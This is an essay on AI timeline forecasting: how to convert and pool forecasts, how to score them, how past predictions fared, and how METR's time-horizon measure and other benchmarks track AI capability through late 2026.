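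The group's older forecasts are harder to convert. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) admitted that they had never been clear about this condition. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the group were explicitly assuming there would be none. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Anyone comparing their January dates with their November ones may be comparing answers to slightly different questions.

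### Converting to cumulative probabilities

A forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are already cumulative probabilities. A straight line between two known points gives a reasonable estimate for the dates in between. Beyond the outermost points, one can only say that the probability is more or less than the value at the nearest point. A most likely year can't be converted to a cumulative probability without the rest of the distribution.

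It also matters whether a number is a model's output or a person's forecast. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance that, by January 2030, a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Halstead thought this was too confident and forecast 60%. In January, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's for automated coding and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI.

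Medians alone leave out most of what these forecasters think. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay quoted 10% to 90% ranges for superintelligence from January 2026, which spanned 168 years for Kokotajlo and 137 for Lifland. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, and his median for TED-AI that month was four years earlier than Lifland's. But for superintelligence, his 10% date was only one year earlier than Lifland's, and his 90% date was thirty years later.

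A range of this kind is easy to confuse with the spread of a group's medians. Attendees at the February summit on catastrophic risk mostly had similar medians, but each attendee's own range may still have spanned decades.

### The implied yearly chance

When a forecaster gives nothing except a median, a simple formula turns it into a chance per year. Suppose that the event has the same chance of happening at every moment, at a rate of *h* per year. The probability that it has still not happened after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). At the median this equals one half, so

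*h* = ln 2 / *T* ≈ 0.693 / *T*

where *T* is the number of years to the median. The table applies this from the end of 2026. Its last column shows what a constant chance would imply for the next four years.

| Median year | Years away | Implied yearly chance | Implied chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 7 | 9.9% | 33% |
| 2040 | 14 | 5.0% | 18% |
| 2050 | 24 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 2057 | 31 | 2.2% | 9% |
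| 2116 | 90 | 0.8% | 3% |

(Strictly, *h* is a rate, and the chance within one year is slightly lower. For a median 14 years away it is 4.8% rather than 5.0%.)

The conversion makes some disagreements look smaller. The yearly probabilities implied by medians of 2040 and 2050 differ by only about two percentage points. If five more years passed without the event, the odds that the 2050 forecast is right rather than the 2040 one would rise by a factor of just 1.1. A median of 2116 is a much bolder claim, because it implies only about a 3% chance of the event in the rest of this decade.

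Hardly any forecasters believe the yearly chance is constant, though. In March 2026, according to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI gave a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. These are shares of the total probability, so converting them to yearly chances requires dividing by the probability that TED-AI has not yet arrived. This gives about 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year during the next term, 10% a year during the following one, and at most 7% a year from then until 2050. The expert panel's figures, by contrast, imply about 1.7% a year until 2039, then roughly 2.6% or 2.7% a year until 2065.

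The yearly chance should rise if AI speeds up AI research or investment keeps growing. It should eventually fall for a forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because each year without success is evidence that it is harder than it looked. A constant chance ignores both effects, so the formula is best used only for forecasts that give just a median.

For very early dates, even the assumed point within the year matters. The AI Futures Project reads "2028" as the middle of 2028 unless the forecaster has given a more specific date, while the table counts to the end of the year. A median of 2028 implies a 46% chance per year on the first reading and 35% on the second.

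### Comparing at fixed dates

The next table uses the steps above to compare the main forecasts. Approximate figures come from straight lines between the points each source published, and none extend beyond those points.

| Forecast | Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks, 2023 | HLMI, if science is not disrupted | just under 20% | about 37% | about 51% |
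| Grace and colleagues, occupations, 2023 | Full automation of labour | under 10% | about 12% | about 19% |
| Both questions, pooled by Adamczewski | Either | under 20% | under 20% | about 22% |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | under 20% | about 22% | 40% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 25% | over 50% | over 50% |
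| Metaculus users, summer or autumn 2026 | General AI, including robotics | about 50% | over 75% | over 75% |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that transforms the world | just under 20% | just over 50% | over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | TED-AI | about 50% | 76% to 90% | 76% to 90% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows development | at least 35% to 65% | not given | not given |

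The 2023 survey's HLMI median (2047) and the panel's conditional median (2050) are close, but when both forecasts are put into the same terms, the probability of arrival by 2040 is about 37% in the survey and about 22% in the panel. The panel appears more cautious even though its AGI doesn't have to do physical work. This may be partly because its question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists.

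The forecasts in the table are still for different events, and arithmetic can't change that. None of them is for superintelligence, so anyone who wants a date for it has to estimate how long after one of these milestones it would arrive, and should add that estimate to the milestone's whole distribution, not just the median.

### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to average them. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at roughly 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at roughly 50%, so the average is 35%.

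An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains as an ordinary average of the log-odds. Forecasts of 20% and 50% have odds of 0.25 (1 to 4) and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of 0.25 × 1, which is 0.5 (1 to 2), or a 33% chance.

The two methods nearly agree here, but they diverge when a forecaster is very confident. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The plain average hardly changes, from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity improves the combined forecast if the 0.1% forecaster really knows something, but makes it worse if they are merely overconfident. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% determines the combined answer, whatever everyone else thinks. Many respondents to the 2023 survey gave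 such answers, so Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the raw data.

If forecasts are scored by squared error, their plain average also never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested AI-generated forecasts and found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat plain averaging. Few people making AI timelines have a record good enough to justify trusting their extreme numbers, so the plain average is the safer default.

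Averaging the *years* is much worse. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, because the survey's organisers had to enter "never" as 100 million years. Averaging the probabilities for each date is better, and it keeps the early and late tails. Ord suggests that such a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Ajeya Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts would be a respectable timeline in itself.

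*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right rule for combining forecasts also depends on how the forecasters reached their numbers. Averaging is correct when each number follows from a different account of the world and only one account is true. That roughly describes Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have seen much the same evidence and differ over how far AI can improve itself without more chips and data. Each number should then be weighted by the probability that its account is right, so using equal weights means judging the accounts equally likely.

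When forecasters hold separate evidence, the combined answer can lie outside the range of their individual answers. Suppose two people both start by giving a milestone a 10% chance, and each then finds a different piece of evidence and moves to 40%. If the two pieces are independent, somebody who knows both should go to 80%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 6, and together they raise the starting odds of 1 to 9 to 36 to 9. But if both people moved to 40% after reading the same report, the combined answer is still 40%, and treating their evidence as independent would wrongly double it.

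Forecasters share much of their evidence in this way, and METR's report on Anthropic is the latest example. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's measurements of task time horizon the best individual evidence on when coding will be automated. Forecasters also rely on each other's judgment. In August, Kokotajlo set one of his model's inputs, the doubling time of AI's boost to coding speed, at 5 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, but he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

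Agreement between methods needs the same check. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three ways of forecasting automated coding, based on task time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. The data were different, but the same person chose the inputs and fed them into the same model. The authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Sarma and colleagues go further, arguing that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are independent, so the shift of all three towards earlier dates strengthens the case for those dates. But the people behind all three had watched the same AI systems come out, so the shift is weaker evidence than three independent shifts would be.

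A practical remedy is to group forecasts by their main evidence, average within each group and then average the groups. If five forecasters rely on one report and say 50%, and a sixth works from other evidence and says 20%, a plain average gives 45%. Averaging the two groups gives 35%. Dividing forecasters into groups takes judgement, and few forecasters say whose views influenced their number or by how much. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. To avoid chains of people deferring to each other, this commenter usually publishes a number close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.

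## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the old predictions gave dates that were much too early. In recent years researchers have also collected forecasts of many smaller steps, and some of those dates have now passed. Most of the recent forecasts of what AI would do within a few years gave dates that were too late.

### How to score a forecast

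If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the *Brier score* is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores 2.30 if it happens, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.69.

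Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting a bolder 10% would worsen it to 0.25.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and the logarithmic score for a forecast of 0% is infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore better for questions about superintelligence, since a government might reasonably prepare for a 1% chance and ignore a 0.1% chance.

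Either score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much harder than others. The fairest comparison is between people who answered the same questions at the same time.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. By the 1990s both dates had passed, and machines could do very little of the work that people do.

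Simon and Minsky were among the best-informed people in the field. They had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles within a few years of the first attempts, and they expected the rest of human ability to follow. But recognising a cup or walking across a room turned out to be much harder for machines than logic.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range is near enough to attract attention but won't be checked soon, so the cluster suggests that many predictors were guessing. The expert panel's forecast of 2050, which is 24 years away, fits this pattern, and a forecast of 2027 doesn't, although people usually cite the finding against early timelines.

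The cluster contains only thirty or forty predictions from six decades, too few to support much more than a warning. They are also not a random sample, because someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date.

Any such collection is also biased, because until human-level AI exists, a prediction of when it will arrive can only be shown wrong if the date was too early. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take until 2200 may be wrong by more than Simon was, but nobody can show that yet. The long list of failed predictions shows that experts can be badly overconfident about early dates, but not that early dates are wrong more often than late ones.

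The dates of some more recent predictions by company leaders have also passed. In April 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human within two years. By April 2026, no AI could outdo the smartest people at everything. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That hadn't happened across the industry by September, though AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

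Amodei's claim fits a rule of thumb from Todd, who graded forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well. A delay of up to a year is a much smaller error than Simon's. But the rule is based on short-term claims, and there is no evidence that it holds for predictions several years ahead.

### Forecasts that came too late

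AI has done simple things sooner than AI researchers expected. In the 2022 edition of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a harder test, because its organisers rewarded accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discuss and revise their forecasts over four months, ending on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts in the relevant fields gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups did badly on this question, and the superforecasters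 did worse despite their better general record, with a logarithmic score of 3.8 against the experts' 2.5 (lower is better).

The superforecasters were also cautious about computing power. A model by Ajeya Cotra estimates when someone could afford enough computing power to train AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. With the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, it gives about a 3% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2050, according to an account of the tournament by the researcher Rose Hadshar. Cotra's own inputs from 2020 had given about 8% and 46%, and by 2022 Cotra had moved the median for such AI from 2050 to 2040. None of those dates has arrived, so the comparison shows only that the superforecasters expected slower progress than Cotra did in 2020, when Cotra's median was already later than the one Cotra soon adopted.

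The superforecasters' longer-range answers were also unstable. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance by 2100. In a survey shortly afterwards, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey used a more demanding definition (cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or a comparably profound change) and offered no reward for accuracy. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that many superforecasters had no firm view about the second half of the century.

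More recent forecasters have seen ChatGPT and its successors, but they have still tended to underestimate the pace of progress. The panel's experts forecast a task time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours. The best measured figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April, and 3.1 hours by 8 May. That increase, in under three weeks, was 84% of what the experts had expected over eight months. Their forecast could still be right, but only if progress on this measure almost stops for the rest of the year.

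Cotra's forecast for the 50% version of the measure also soon looked too low. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 by the end of the year, so the forecast already assumed faster progress than the trend. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

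That conclusion rests partly on judgement. METR's 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Even so, going from 12 hours to 24 in ten months requires only one doubling, and in earlier years the figure had doubled nearly twice a year. The original median therefore looks too low, even if METR's measurement was somewhat too high.

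### One surprise and several

The clearest recent surprise came in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it.

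The panel didn't forecast September 2026, so its answer has to be converted to that date. At a constant rate *h*, a 60% chance over 15.4 years means 1 − e^(−15.4*h*) = 0.6, which gives *h* ≈ 0.06 per year. That is about a 7% chance over the roughly 14 months to September 2026. The panel also gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, which implies about 5% by September 2026.

These figures probably make the panel's forecasts look better than they were. An expert who expected AI to improve would have put less of the probability in the first year and more in the 2030s. But some panellists gave low answers for 2027 because the question resolves through the Clay institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Murphy and colleagues also require a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without AI. So an expert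 could have given 3% by 2027 and still thought a solution by then quite likely. The 60% for 2040 largely avoids this problem, because a two-year delay matters little over 15 years.

Events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so one such surprise doesn't show that the panel was miscalibrated. It is, however, a reason to trust the bolder panellists more. The boldest tenth gave at least a 44.5% chance by the end of 2027, and the most cautious quarter gave 3% or less. At a constant rate, those forecasts imply at least about 25% and at most about 1.5% by September 2026. A reader who had trusted a 44.5% forecaster and a 3% forecaster equally should now give the bolder one about 94% of the weight, at least on questions about AI and mathematics.

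Many of the bolder panellists relied on Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see it in "the next year or year and a half". One of the more cautious panellists dismissed predictions from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026, and a different company published the solution two months later. The president of the Clay institute had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis's forecast was far more accurate, even though he had a commercial interest and the president did not.

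Several surprises are much stronger evidence than one, if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 7% to each of twenty unrelated events. One or two should happen. If the forecasts were calibrated, five or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so seeing five would be good reason to conclude that the forecaster's probabilities are too low.

The actual surprises are not independent. Olympiad problems, Millennium problems, Python code and METR's tasks are mostly mathematics or software, where computers can often check answers and AI companies can train their models on huge numbers of checked answers. Nearly all the surprises could have the same cause, which is that this kind of training worked better than expected. They are convincing evidence that forecasters underestimated AI at mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

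People also notice surprises more than accurate forecasts. The institute's tournament and panel largely avoid this bias because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Todd made his scorecard afterwards, and its verdict supports his own view, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, he does grade his own numbers for the end of 2026 as too slow.

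Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035, based on only 17 people's answers. The question requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. A less strict version of this event seems to have happened already, so the forecast can look badly out of date when its conditions are just harder to meet.

### How one group changed its dates

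The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to show how a group revises its forecasts in response to evidence. The table lists its median forecasts for TED-AI, which it also calls AGI.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point, published with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the group's model and signs that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
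| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Same | METR's report on Anthropic |

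Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both moved earlier again in April, partly because of new measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that task time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, and new data led Kokotajlo to choose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo's median also moved because he lowered the task time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. He made that change because a new model had impressed him, not because of a measured trend.

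*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's own scenario with what happened and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A different averaging method, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered worse, gave 75% or 84%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author had described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", so the group should have expected progress to be somewhat slower.

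Some of the scenario's predictions were less accurate. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the largest error among the measured predictions was about how much the public would care about AI. But in November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's estimates as putting AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario.

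### Why revisions should not be predictable

Forecasters who can foresee a change in their forecast should make it now. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If a coming report is equally likely to move a forecaster to 60% or to 20%, the forecaster's probability now should be 40%.

The rule applies to the average revision, so the direction of a revision can still be predictable. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance. Each quarter there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would raise the forecast to 75%, and without one it falls to 25%. The average is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%, as the rule requires, but nine in ten revisions are downward. FutureSearch's version of the rule, that good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next update, is therefore slightly too strong.

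The rule also doesn't apply directly to median years. With a constant 5% chance per year, the median is always about 14 years away, so it moves a year later every year until the event happens. A sensible forecaster's median may therefore drift slowly later. New evidence should make forecasters less uncertain on average, though it won't always. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if timelines seemed to be getting longer, the group might become less confident, because its probability would spread over more years.

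A long run of large moves earlier is more suspicious, because the passage of time alone tends to move forecasts later. In AI Futures Project's account of its forecasts, for example, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If moves in either direction were equally likely, five in a row in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen. He wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests. In 2021 he had deliberately chosen later dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards early ones. He seems to have corrected for that bias too strongly and then adjusted too slowly.

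Tadepalli calls the recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and thinks people are moving too quickly after METR's report. This criticism is hard to apply to the AI Futures Project over the past two years, because the group moved its forecasts years later in 2025, but it is more plausible for the updates in November. Tadepalli cites contrary evidence, including a survey of OpenAI's researchers that implies a much smaller boost from AI, and Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field without the acceleration that Anthropic appears to have had. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later became less comfortable with them.

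A short calculation shows why a surprising measurement can lead people to move too far. The group's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group later read into METR's report. Suppose, for illustration, that a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real rises to only 25%:

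0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

If the model was overconfident and the right starting figure was 15%, the answer is 59%. A large revision therefore makes sense only if the group also thinks its August model was wrong. The group does think so and has listed possible faults, but its search for them was preliminary. The November revision seems to be in the right direction but may be too large. If later estimates of the speed-up are well below 1.7, the same forecasters should move their forecasts back by a comparable amount. Whether they do will be a better test of Tadepalli's charge than any evidence available now.

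### From test scores to superintelligence

When AI scores higher on tests than a forecaster predicted, it may be more capable in general than the forecaster thought, which would mean superintelligence is closer. Alternatively, the tests may be a weaker measure of general ability than they seemed.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and it couldn't do anything else of importance. People had been mistaken to treat chess as a test of general intelligence.

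The chess precedent is weaker than it looks, because the same models that now solve research problems in mathematics also write software and answer medical questions. High scores in one field therefore usually come with real ability in others. Errors in forecasts about mathematics and coding should also carry over most directly to forecasts of automated AI research, which is largely mathematics and coding. They carry over less to forecasts of TED-AI, which must also match the best experts in fields where answers can't be checked quickly, and least to forecasts that include physical work.

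The surprises do undermine one late view. In 2025 the panel's experts gave, on average, a 28% chance that "slow progress" would best describe AI at the end of 2030. In that scenario AI rarely solves difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. This account of AI's intellectual limits was already wrong for mathematics in 2026, though the scenario's predictions about household robots and self-driving cars may still hold.

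By contrast, forecasts of AI in everyday use have often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ them. In 2019 Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but there were none. Both men underestimated how hard it is to turn a promising system into a replacement for a worker.

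In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that its capabilities grow faster than they are put to use. He expected self-driving taxis to spread slowly because each city has its own regulations. The comparison fits taxis and radiology well but software badly, since Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats that growth as useful evidence about capability.

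Measurements of everyday use can also be wrong. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of American working hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told them that the figure in late 2024 was 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert had predicted 18%, which is nine times the original figure but only a little over four times the revised one. Some of the apparent lag between AI's capabilities and its use may come from undercounting that use.

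## Measuring what AI can do now and how fast it improves

AI now helps solve famous problems in mathematics but still fails at ordinary office work, so no single score describes how capable it is. Forecasters rely most on METR's task time horizon because its units are easy to understand and its trend easy to extend. But the time horizon mainly covers software work, so forecasters also need evidence from other kinds of tasks.

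### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.
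2. Each AI model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% task time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% one is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic one. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

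*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% task time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an illustrative model with *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 1, the 80% figure is 4 hours and the 99% figure is just under 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A 16-hour task time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could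 do them separately.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code would need less time, so the measure overstates how much of that employee's working day an AI could replace.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its figures for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift every model's figure by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the figures by 28%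 to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and AI would have improved faster than the trend suggests.

A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how much harder tasks get for AI as the time humans need for them increases. Between about two and 30 minutes, the difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the most recent doublings are easier to compare.

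### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models. In May, METR began warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In February, it had given one model a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace.

METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year. METR's original estimate in 2025 was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold per year. (Progress inside Anthropic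 may be faster still, since METR estimated that the company's own benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports.)

The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a test task. "About a work week" is therefore best read as a range. An error as large as ErnestScribbler's would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

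It is unclear whether the faster doubling will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's data showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

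METR also tested work that depends on judgement, and AI did worse at it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, as a year ago METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

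These results matter for forecasts because designing good experiments is a large part of AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to be excellent at it. They don't show how long reaching that level will take, because METR has only a few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year can't be converted into a doubling time.

### Freelance work, exams and a proof

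The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

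This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond software tests, because the projects came from a real market. But Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at only about 21%, so much of the rise comes from one new model. Fable 5.2 still fails to match the professional on most projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones it will get right has to check them all.

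AI has improved almost as much on exam questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) consists of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2%. Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but tools can't explain most of a gap that large.

The most impressive single result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language certified it. The result refutes the claim that AI can only recombine what mathematicians already know how to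 prove, but it doesn't show that AI can do such work alone, because Alpöge guided the approach.

A proof shows the best that AI can do with help and many attempts, but users also need to know how often it fails at ordinary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and small changes to the wording, their average score fell to 86%.

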